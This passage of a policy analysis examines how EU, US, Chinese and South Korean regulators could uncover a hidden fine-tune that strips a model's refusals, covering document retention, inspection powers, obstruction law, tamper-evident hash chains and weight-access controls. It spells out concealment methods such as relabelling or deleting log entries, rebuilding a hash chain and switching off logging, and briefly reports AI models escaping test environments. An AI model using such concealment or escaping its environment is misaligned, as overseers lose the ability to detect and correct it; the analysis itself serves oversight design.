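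The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release, but the Commission's deadline for imposing a fine can fall later than that. The Commission has five years to fine a company for a false answer, or up to ten if it keeps restarting that period. Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027 and so must keep the documents until January 2037. If it gives the Commission a false answer in June 2028, the Commission can fine it until June 2033, or June 2038 at the latest, so the documents will usually still exist. But if it gives the false answer in June 2035, the Commission has until at least June 2040, more than three years after the company may throw the documents away.

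A hidden training run might extend the five-year time limit on penalties, because the duty to keep documentation up to date is continuing. If the company should have documented the run and never did, the Commission could argue that the breach is still going on and the five years have not begun. The limit applies only to penalties, so it does not stop the Commission from asking for information about an older run.

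Neither period prevents the training logs from being deleted. If the scheduler automatically deletes entries after 90 days, the Commission could still have nearly five years to punish a false answer after the best evidence against it is gone.

### Trade secrets and security

A frontier model's weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and a company can reasonably worry about who sees them. Competitors would like the source code and the details of the training method. Foreign intelligence services would probably want the weights as well, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft.

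EU rules limit competitors' access to business secrets in the Commission's files. Once the Commission has opened proceedings, it may disclose these secrets only under set procedures. A company under investigation can see the documents cited against it, with other people's secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted versions but may not share them with the company. If one of them takes a job with the company within three years of the investigation, that person and the company must both tell the Commission. Companies must justify each claim of secrecy, or the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

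Outside experts who test models for the Commission must be independent of AI providers. To judge independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management and staff, and at any contract with a provider in at least the preceding 12 months. It must also assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and the experts must maintain those arrangements throughout the appointment. A provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if the expert loses independence or fails to protect secrets.

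Confidentiality rules bind only the people who agree to them, so they do not prevent hackers from stealing model weights. It would therefore be safer for evaluators to work on the developer's own machines than to take a copy of the weights away, and the implementing regulation allows this. However, this makes it easier for the developer to watch the evaluators or interfere with the test. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which would reduce that problem but give attackers another target.

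The security objection to disclosure is much weaker for logs than for weights. A list of jobs with dates, accounts and chip counts might interest a competitor, but nobody could use it to run a model. A regulator worried about hidden training runs could ask for the list without requesting the weights.

### Investigators in the United States

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on reports that companies send to the state. State officials use general investigative law to get anything more. California's Attorney General can subpoena documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit, and New York's has a similar power when investigating persistent fraud or illegality. If a company refuses, the state must ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

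In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency may investigate merely to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law. Its demand must be within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. State courts apply broadly similar tests. A state could therefore subpoena the scheduler's log and the log of access to the weights directly, as long as it could explain how they related to a suspected violation, such as a false statement about a company's framework.

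A subpoena can take months if the company contests it. California's dispute with OpenAI over the state's questions suggests that a regulator and a well-funded company can disagree for some time about whether the company's answers are sufficient.

New York's new office inside the Department of Financial Services will receive information more steadily. Its staff could notice if a company's regular summaries of internal-use risk changed abruptly or contradicted its published framework. The state would probably rely on its Attorney General for a full investigation, though.

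At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can issue civil investigative demands for documents, written answers and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. It can also order companies to file special reports even when it doesn't suspect wrongdoing. In 2023, it asked OpenAI to explain, among other things, how the company obtained its training data and trained its models. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC enforces consumer law, so it would need to connect a training log to something like a misleading promise about safety. That connection would be hard to make for a private fine-tune that no customer uses, unless the company had told the public that it never did that kind of training.

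None of these powers allows officials to arrive unannounced and copy a server. For that, prosecutors need a search warrant, which a judge will grant only if there is probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. Removing a model's refusals is not obviously a crime in itself, although what the executive planned to do with the model might be. American authorities have a practical advantage over the Commission because most of the large developers and many of their clusters are in the United States.

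### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to cooperate with official inspections. Under Article 19, a provider must explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithms work, and must give inspectors the technical and data support they need. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The duty to explain is broad, but a company could satisfy it without listing its training runs, because it concerns data and how algorithms work. The measures also exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An executive there might argue that the measures don't cover a private copy of a model for the same reason, although Chinese authorities can demand information under other laws.

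South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a power to enter AI developers' premises. If the science ministry learns of or suspects certain violations, it can demand materials from an AI company or send officials to its offices to examine books and documents. The country's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, unless notice might lead to the destruction of evidence. The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has said it will wait at least a year before imposing fines. An inspection would probably deter a frontier developer more than the fine would.

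### Enforcement so far

The Commission first used its powers over general-purpose models in late August 2026, when it sent developers requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq reports that some requests covered copyright and training-data summaries, while others covered safety and security, including outside evaluations, the monitoring of models after release, and protection against physical, human and AI-related threats. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies.

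The exact date of the AI Office's first requests for information is uncertain. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers that dealt with the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a and competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer falsely. Article 91 has no separate rule for simple requests. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A company that treated its letter as optional because of the title would be taking a considerable risk.

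In September, etailment, citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission had sent formal requests to several companies after AI models escaped their test environments, and that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about its plans to test models. Those plans suggest that evaluations under Article 92 will follow, but none of these accounts, the latest being Mätzler's from 2 December, describes a completed evaluation, an inspection or a fine. The questions they describe concern safety practices, security and copyright, and a company could have answered them all accurately without producing a training log.

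### The search for the hidden fine-tune

Without a tip-off, the AI Office could send the executive's company a routine request for the technical documentation and the Model Report. If the compliance staff didn't know about the private copy, both documents would omit it. Because the documents would agree with each other, an official would have no reason to ask for more.

A tip-off would let the Commission request specific records. If an employee told the AI Office that a small team had copied the weights in March, the Commission could ask for that month's access log, the scheduler's entries for the same accounts, the names of everyone on the team and an evaluation of the copy. The company would have to produce the records, explain their absence or lie about a specific event that at least one witness could describe.

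Even without a tip-off about a hidden training run, the Commission could request a list of every job since the model's release that read its weights, with the account, date, purpose and resulting checkpoint. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect those models from theft and assess the risks they pose, so the AI Office could argue that it needs the list to assess compliance. An inspector could then compare the list with the versions that the company had declared and ask about any checkpoint that didn't match.

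A large developer might have tens of thousands of such jobs in a year, most of them tests and abandoned experiments. The AI Office would need software to sort them and staff who understood them. The company would probably call the request disproportionate. A random sample of a few hundred jobs would be easier to defend, but a sample of 400 from 20,000 jobs would have only a 2 percent chance of including any particular one.

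The executive's team could also label the run as routine safety testing so that its entry on the list looked innocent, or remove the entry before the company replied. The AI Office would then need a second source that the executive did not control, such as a cloud provider's usage records. Article 91 covers only the model provider, so unless the cloud company cooperated voluntarily, the AI Office would have to ask the executive's own company for those records.

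## Falsified and destroyed records

The executive's team could tamper with the records of the hidden fine-tune in three ways. It could write a false document, such as a Model Report stating that every internal version still has its refusals. It could alter a log, such as by changing the job's stated purpose from "remove refusals" to "routine safety test". Or it could destroy a record by deleting the scheduler entry or the new checkpoint.

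An investigator could expose the false Model Report by comparing it with an unaltered scheduler log. If the team has also altered the log, the two will match, and the investigator will need a third source. A deleted entry may leave a gap, such as job numbers that jump from 4071 to 4073, but the company could blame a crash or a routine clean-up.

Four sets of rules matter most when training records are falsified or destroyed. The AI Act and SB 53 penalise companies for some kinds of false information. Section 1519 of Title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to tamper with records to obstruct a federal investigation. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal judge can do when one side in a lawsuit loses electronic evidence.

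| Law | False document | Altered log | Destroyed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, for required documentation and answers to the Commission | Only if the company relies on it in one of those | Not in itself, but a misleading answer about the loss counts |
| SB 53 | Yes, for statements about catastrophic risk or the company's framework | Only if it breaks a promise in the framework or supports a false statement | Only if it breaks a promise in the framework |
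| Section 1519 | Yes, with intent to obstruct a federal matter | Yes, with the same intent | Yes, with the same intent |
| Rule 37(e) | No | Probably, if the original entry is gone | Yes, if a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable |

### False answers to the European Commission

Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for negligently misleading answers, so a company could be liable if its compliance staff passed on a doctored log that they should have checked. The Act does not expressly prohibit altering the log, and if the Commission never asks about the altered entry, the company has not given a false answer.

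Deletion is harder for the Commission to punish. A company that deletes scheduler entries after 90 days and says so has answered correctly. If it adds that the policy is meant to save storage, when the executive introduced it to hide the run, its answer is misleading. The Commission would need evidence of the executive's reasons to prove this.

A company that receives preliminary findings against it can also lie in its written defence. The implementing regulation requires the defence to be correct, complete and not misleading, but Article 101's list of conduct that can lead to a fine mentions answers to requests and not the defence. It is therefore unclear whether the European Commission could fine the company separately for the lie. The Commission can, however, reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a false defence that ends one investigation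 might not protect the company from another.

### The federal obstruction statute

Congress created section 1519 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code in 2002 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had destroyed documents about its client Enron. The section covers anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record, or makes a false entry in one, to obstruct or influence a federal matter. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, a fine or both. The section applies to individuals, so an executive and an engineer who falsified a training log could both face charges.

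Under the Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, prosecutors must prove two things beyond reasonable doubt:

1. The defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record, document or tangible object.
2. The defendant intended to obstruct or influence an actual or contemplated investigation of a federal matter.

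A defendant can be guilty even if the investigation has not begun. Obstruction must be a substantial aim, but it need not be the only one. An engineer who deleted a checkpoint partly to free up storage and partly to keep it from investigators could be guilty.

In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a fisherman had not violated 18 U.S.C. § 1519 by getting rid of undersized fish, because a "tangible object" must be something people use to record or preserve information. Training logs are plainly records, and a drive full of checkpoints should meet the *Yates* test for a tangible object.

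Proving that someone destroyed a digital record can be difficult. In *United States v. Katakis* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld an acquittal because the government had not proved that a man who meant to delete emails had succeeded. The court also held that moving them to a "deleted items" folder did not count as concealment. Prosecutors might similarly struggle to show that a training log entry had ever existed if a developer removed the only copy.

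Section 1519 also covers only federal matters, so it would not apply if the executive's team falsified a log solely to mislead California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office or the EU's AI Office. It could apply if there were a federal investigation into the same conduct, even if the defendant did not know that the matter was federal. The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 investigation of several AI developers could be such a matter, if the team intended to obstruct it.

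State criminal law fills part of this gap. California makes it a misdemeanour to destroy or conceal a record that someone knows is about to be used as evidence in a lawful investigation. New York makes it an offence to falsify business records, including computer data, whether or not there is an investigation. The offence covers anyone who, with intent to defraud, makes a false entry in a company's records or alters or deletes a true one. It becomes a felony, punishable by up to four years in prison, if the person also intended to commit or conceal another crime. Prosecutors would need to connect the conduct to New York and show whom the team meant to defraud, perhaps the board or investors.

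Section 1520 of the federal criminal code requires accountants who audit companies with publicly traded securities to keep their working papers for five years. Those who knowingly and wilfully fail to do so face up to ten years in prison, even if they were not trying to obstruct an investigation. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a comparable rule for training records.

### Evidence lost before a lawsuit

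Investors, customers or the Federal Trade Commission might sue the executive's company in a federal court and ask for its training logs. If the logs were gone, the judge would apply Rule 37(e) by asking:

1. Did the company have to keep the information because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable?
2. Did the company lose it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or replace it from another source?
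4. Did the loss harm the other side's case?
5. Did the company intend to deprive the other side of the information?

If the answers to the first four questions are yes, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", a phrase that Taft's *The Purpose of Proposed Rule 37(e)* highlights. For example, the judge might let the other side tell the jury about the missing log. If the answer to the fifth question is also yes, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it.

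Allman (2024) stresses that these severe measures require "specific intent". Before the current rule took effect in December 2015, several federal appeals courts let judges draw such a presumption from negligence, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The stricter test applies only to electronic information, which includes nearly all training logs. Judges can't use their general powers or state law to get around it, according to a drafters' note on the e-Discovery Team blog, but some states may still allow a separate claim for destroying evidence.

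Rule 37(e) does not apply in state courts, where California's Attorney General would normally sue under SB 53. California has its own rules on lost evidence.

A company may generally delete data that no law requires it to keep, unless it should foresee a lawsuit. The timing of a deletion therefore matters, as in a dispute over two of OpenAI's datasets. In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI turned them into the Books1 and Books2 datasets, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted both datasets in mid-2022. Authors later sued for copyright infringement. OpenAI's lawyers told them in 2024 that it had deleted the datasets "due to non-use" before anyone had sued, according to Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

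The authors wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the datasets, but OpenAI withdrew its earlier explanation and said that its discussions with lawyers were privileged. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over communications about the deletion. According to ArcaMax, she noted that OpenAI said it had never deleted any other training datasets. In February 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein overturned her order, but he agreed with her that the authors had not shown that the communications furthered a crime or fraud, which would have removed the privilege.

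Stein did not rule on whether the deletion was improper. OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say they are incomplete. The ruling protects legal advice, not facts, and Stein criticised OpenAI for telling a witness not to answer a question about non-privileged facts.

An executive could exploit attorney-client privilege by asking a company lawyer whether it was safe to delete the logs of a hidden training run. Investigators could still ask who deleted the logs and when, but they might not see the lawyer's advice. A judge could set the privilege aside if investigators had evidence that the executive sought the advice to conceal a crime.

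### The order to keep ChatGPT's outputs

In the same group of lawsuits, The New York Times and other news organisations wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The evidence was in OpenAI's output logs, which record what its models produced for users. In January 2025, Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs and asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete.

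By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without a court order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the newspapers' demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to users. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also affected business customers who used OpenAI's API without an agreement that the company would store nothing. Users who had shared medical or family problems with ChatGPT had a strong interest in deletion, and they were not parties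 to the lawsuit.

Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that Wang declined within days to reconsider the order because she thought it too early to weigh its burden against its value. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

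The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users were. The agreement left both sides' ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) unchanged.

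In March 2026, Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs and postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the news organisations filed a motion asking for sanctions again, alleging that OpenAI had destroyed millions of chat histories and misrepresented its ability to search its training data, according to Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a press statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August, it told the court that it had not violated a preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion yet.

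The preservation order covered chat outputs but not training logs, so OpenAI could have complied fully while deleting every scheduler entry from its training cluster, unless another duty required it to keep them. A similar order for training logs would raise a much weaker privacy objection, since those logs mainly identify a company's own staff. They also take up far less space than billions of conversations.

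A court can make such an order only after someone has sued and asked for it. The news organisations knew that ChatGPT's logs existed and had a good idea of what they would show, but nobody outside the executive's team knows about the hidden fine-tune. An order also comes too late for anything the company has already deleted. In the news organisations' case, nearly four months passed between Wang's first refusal and her order.

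### A hash chain worked by hand

An integrity rule could penalise a company for storing its logs in a way that lets changes go unnoticed. A regulator could then act without proving what the original entry contained or why someone changed it.

A hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before, is one way to comply. Suppose a log has three entries, each giving only the number of chips a job used: 64, 512 and 128. The job with 512 chips is the hidden fine-tune. Each fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 3, adding the number of chips, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is taken to be 0.

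- Entry one: 3 × 0 + 64 = 64, so the fingerprint is 64.
- Entry two: 3 × 64 + 512 = 704, which leaves a remainder of 25.
- Entry three: 3 × 25 + 128 = 203, which leaves a remainder of 9.

The team changes entry two from 512 chips to 8 to make it look like a small test. The correct fingerprint for entry two would now be 6, because 3 × 64 + 8 = 200, but the log still has 25. An auditor who repeats the calculation will find the error. If the team replaces the 25 with a 6, the error moves to entry three, whose fingerprint should now be 49 instead of 9. If the team corrects that too, the chain is consistent again.

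| Entry | Honest log | Only entry two changed | Chain rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 64 chips, fingerprint 64 | 64 chips, fingerprint 64 | 64 chips, fingerprint 64 |
| Two | 512 chips, fingerprint 25 | 8 chips, fingerprint 25 (wrong) | 8 chips, fingerprint 6 |
| Three | 128 chips, fingerprint 9 | 128 chips, fingerprint 9 | 128 chips, fingerprint 49 |

Anyone who controls the entire log can rebuild it in this way, and a computer could do it for millions of entries in seconds. To make this detectable, the company must give the last fingerprint, 9, to someone outside its control before the team makes the change. The rebuilt chain ends in 49, which doesn't match the 9 held outside. The same comparison would show if the team had cut off the end of the log, because a log containing only the first two entries would otherwise look complete.

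This toy formula is easy to cheat because there are only 97 possible fingerprints. If the team wrote 27 chips instead of 8, entry two would still have the fingerprint 25, so the fingerprint wouldn't reveal the change. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

The company would also need to lodge fingerprints often. If it lodged them only at midnight, the team could start the run at nine in the morning and rewrite the entry that evening. Each fingerprint is only 32 bytes long and reveals practically nothing about the log, so a company could send one to a regulator every minute without disclosing trade secrets. But if the team entered a false purpose when it started the job, the chain would preserve the false entry.

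### Rules for stockbrokers and drug makers

Other industries already have rules to protect the integrity of records. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbroking firms to keep many of their business records, often for three or six years. Under paragraph (f), a firm that keeps them electronically must either use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase until the retention period ends, or keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who did it, and must let the SEC recreate the original record.

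Until the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms had only the first option, which many found outdated and hard to use with ordinary business software. The rule also requires a senior officer or an outside party to promise in writing to give regulators the firm's electronic records if the firm does not. That promise would be more useful against a dishonest chief executive if it came from an outside party with its own access to the records.

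The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for electronic records that its regulations require, such as those from drug manufacturing and clinical trials. Under 21 CFR 11.10(e), a company must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time of each entry, change and deletion. A change must not hide the earlier information. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record and let FDA inspectors review and copy it.

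| | SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | FDA rule 21 CFR 11.10(e) | EU Code of Practice, Measure 1.3 | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on the companies it covers | Yes | Yes | No, voluntary | Yes |
| Earlier version must survive a change | Yes | Yes | Not under this measure, though Measure 1.1 keeps old versions | No express rule |
| Automatic record of changes | Yes, unless nobody can rewrite the storage | Yes | No | No |
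| Covers training logs | No | No | Probably not | No, unless the company's framework does |

None of the AI laws considered so far requires as much as the SEC or the FDA does. Measure 1.3 of the Code comes closest, but it does not specify how to protect the documentation. Providers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but the relevant articles of the AI Act do not require non-rewritable storage or an audit trail of changes.

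Legislators could not simply copy Rule 17a-4(f) into AI law, because the SEC and FDA rules protect records that other rules already require companies to keep. An AI law would first have to require developers to keep scheduler entries, configuration files and logs of access to model weights, and could then require them to keep those records intact. A company that can afford to train a frontier model should be able to afford this, since cloud providers already sell banks storage that cannot be overwritten.

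Even these rules depend partly on the company. In a system that only keeps an audit trail, an administrator with enough access might disable the trail or edit the database behind it. Storage that cannot be rewritten is safer, but it protects an entry only once the entry is saved there. A cryptographic fingerprint of the records, stored outside the company, would help with both systems.

### Signatures on documents sent to Brussels

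Article 14, the one real technical rule on document integrity in the implementing regulation, requires at least one "qualified electronic signature" on documents that the European Commission receives digitally. A certified provider checks the signer's identity before issuing the signature's certificate, and EU law gives the signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Software calculates the signature from the document's contents, so any later change to the document invalidates the signature. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, it treats the document as not received and gives the sender a chance to fix the problem.

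The signature prevents a company from claiming that an official edited its answer, or from replacing the answer with a better one and claiming to have sent that version originally. It also identifies a person who vouched for the document, which makes it harder for everyone at the company to deny responsibility.

A digital signature shows that a document has not changed since it was signed, but proves nothing about the document's earlier history. If a development team doctors a log on Monday and a compliance officer signs it on Tuesday, the signature will still be valid. The digital seal on the official PDF of the U.S. Code likewise shows only that nobody has altered the file since the Government Publishing Office released it.

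It is also unclear which documents Article 14 covers. Its wording covers any information sent to or by the Commission, but the regulation as a whole deals with model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to a fine. A company might therefore argue that it need not sign a reply to a routine request under Article 91.

Article 14 also lets the Commission set the methods for sharing information in real time. It does not oblige a company to share its training logs. But if the Commission used one of its other powers to obtain live log fingerprints, it would have an outside copy that could be used to detect a rebuilt chain.

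### Expected penalties

The expected penalty for a false statement is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion makes one false statement that could violate both SB 53 and the AI Act, California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine under the AI Act is 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty under SB 53 | Expected penalty under the AI Act |
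|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $6 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |

If hiding the run is worth $50 million to the company, the maximum European fine of $600 million outweighs the benefit once the chance of detection is above about 8 percent. However, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and keep the fine proportionate. If it imposed only a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, the chance of detection would have to be above 83 percent. In California, a single fine would not outweigh the benefit even if detection were certain, and the Attorney General would have to prove more than 50 violations for the total to do so.

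These calculations treat the lie as the only misconduct. The executive may already have broken the law, for example by skipping a risk assessment that the company's framework promised. Falsifying the log could then raise or lower the total expected penalty. Suppose investigators have a 40 percent chance of discovering the skipped assessment from an honest log but only a 10 percent chance if the team falsifies it. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million for the skipped assessment and another $1 million for a false statement about it.

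- With an honest log, the expected penalty is 40 percent of $1 million, or $400,000.
- With a falsified log, it is 10 percent of $2 million, or $200,000.

Falsifying the log therefore halves the expected penalty. Increasing both fines to $600 million would not change this, because the honest company would expect to pay $240 million and the dishonest one $120 million. With these chances of detection, honesty is cheaper only if the fine for the false statement is more than three times the fine for the original misconduct.

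An integrity rule could achieve the same thing without changing the fines, by making falsification easier to detect. If a tamper-evident log raised the chance of catching the dishonest company from 10 to 30 percent, its expected penalty under SB 53 would be $600,000, more than the honest company's $400,000.

These percentages are invented because nobody knows how often AI developers falsify training records or how often regulators would notice. The expected penalties also leave out many other consequences of getting caught. A company that faked its safety records might lose customers, staff and government contracts, or have to delay a sale of shares. For a developer with billions in revenue, those losses could easily exceed $1 million and might exceed the European fine.

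An executive who owned 5 percent of the company would lose about $30 million in share value if the company were fined $600 million, but only $50,000 if it were fined $1 million. Neither the company nor an insurer can serve a prison sentence in the executive's place. Even a small chance of conviction under section 1519 might therefore worry a wealthy executive more than a large corporate fine, although sentences are usually well below the 20-year maximum.

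Personal liability would probably deter the engineer more than the executive. An executive who hopes to gain political power from the private model may expect to escape prosecution. The engineer who would have to change the log faces the same maximum sentence for a much smaller reward, and could refuse to change it.

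## When logging is switched off or a record is never made

The law treats deleting a log entry very differently from switching off logging beforehand, even though an investigator would find the same gap in the log. Suppose two engineers on the executive's team each want to keep the hidden fine-tune out of the scheduler's log. One lets the scheduler write the entry and deletes it that evening, while the other stops the logging before the job starts.

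The first engineer destroyed a record, which may be a crime under section 1519. That section does not cover failing to make a record. Rule 37(e) also covers only evidence that a company once had, and an integrity rule protects only records that exist.

Lawyers call the second engineer's conduct an omission. As a general rule, an omission breaks the law only if there was a duty to act, so the engineer's liability depends on whether some law required the entry. US securities law imposes such a duty for ordinary business records, requiring companies with publicly traded securities to "make and keep" books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. If a company never entered a payment, the authorities don't have to establish whether an entry once existed.

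The EU, California and New York laws require developers to write many documents, but none expressly requires a frontier developer to log its training automatically. The two state laws can make logging compulsory for a developer that promised it in its framework. General cybersecurity law sometimes goes further. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to record network operations and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Those logs might show that an account had copied a very large file, but the law doesn't require a list of training runs.

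### Automatic logs of high-risk systems

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, and help its provider and users monitor it in operation.

Article 12 sets detailed logging requirements for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. This software must be able to log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. A similar log entry for a training job would give its start and end times, the weights it loaded, the dataset and the account that started it. The EU's legislators could evidently specify such a log for training if they wanted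 one.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a matching duty on organisations that use high-risk systems.

Article 12 requires a system to be capable of logging, and Article 19 covers the logs it generates, but neither explicitly requires logging to stay on. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on Providers* therefore slightly overstates the rules when it says systems "must automatically record logs". While logging is turned off, the system generates no logs for Article 19 to cover. An organisation that turned it off would probably break some other duty, such as the duty to follow the provider's instructions, and a court might well decide that the two articles implicitly require logging to stay on.

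One could also argue that Article 12 covers some training. *Record-Keeping*, appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, connects the article to unique identifiers for datasets and runs, which would let someone reconstruct how a company produced a model. This makes some sense, because nobody can tell whether a provider has substantially modified a system without knowing whether it has retrained the model inside. However, the European Commission's *Recital 71* places training processes in the technical documentation, not the logs, and the institute acknowledges that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A run identifier is probably good practice rather than a legal minimum.

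None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as lifts. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The AI Office has a new power to order companies to retain data about certain AI systems, but it can't use this power to recover logs that were never made.

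The executive's private copy might become part of a high-risk system if, for example, the executive used it to decide which employees in Dublin to dismiss. The logs would then cover those decisions but not the fine-tune, which would have finished before logging began.

### Access to the weights under the Code

If developers had to monitor who opens a model's weights, they would detect a hidden fine-tune at its first step, because a team has to read the original weights before it can change them. The most likely place for such a duty is Commitment 6 in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, under which signatories commit to adequate cybersecurity throughout a model's lifecycle.

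Commitment 6 exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is reasonable as a rule about theft, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But a company whose best model falls behind the leading open-weight one can drop all the Code's security measures for its own model, including those that would have recorded where the weights were.

Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" naming the threats it protects against, which have to include insiders. The glossary defines insider threats as "hostile operations" by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and its first example is senior management. A company that prepared only for a thief among its junior staff would therefore fall short. Appendix 4 lists the measures that signatories should take:

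| Measure in Appendix 4 | What it would do about the hidden fine-tune |
|---|---|
| A secure internal registry of every device and location that stores weights | The team would have to register the private copy or leave the registry incomplete |
| Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Nothing, if the copy stays on the company's own cluster |
| Explicit authorisation of each person and program with access, checked at least every six months | Shows who could have opened the weights, but not who did |
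| Intrusion detection on all networks and devices, and a security team to deal with alerts | Might record the job, but an ordinary job from an authorised account may not raise an alert |
| Checks of training data for signs of tampering | Little, since this measure is meant to stop sabotage |

The registry is the most useful of these, because its purpose is "accountability over all copies" of the weights. If an inspector found a copy that wasn't in the registry, that would show the company had departed from the Code, whatever the copy was for. But a registry of current locations need not record past ones. If the team made the copy in March and deleted it in June, an accurate registry in July would look the same as if the copy had never existed.

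Appendix 4 doesn't expressly require companies to log training runs or access to weights. The chapter mentions logging only once, as one possible way to monitor a released model's inputs and outputs. In practice, a company could hardly run access controls and intrusion detection without software that records some of what people do, but the Code doesn't set a period for keeping those records.

METR's sample *Safety Security Framework* (2025) lists "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights" among the protections it takes from the Code. The Code itself calls for limiting how many people have "non-hardened" access, meaning access without extra technical protection. METR's wording is closer to a duty to monitor, and a company that adopted it would struggle to explain why an account was unmonitored. The Code also lets companies replace the listed measures with others that achieve the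 same objectives, if they justify this in the Model Report.

The executive would argue that Commitment 6 concerns "unauthorised" access, and that the chief executive authorised this job. But the glossary's reference to senior management would then have very little effect, since senior managers can authorise most things. Appendix 4 also limits access to "required" persons, and a chief executive seldom needs to open the weights personally. The better reading is that a signatory has to protect the weights from its own chief executive.

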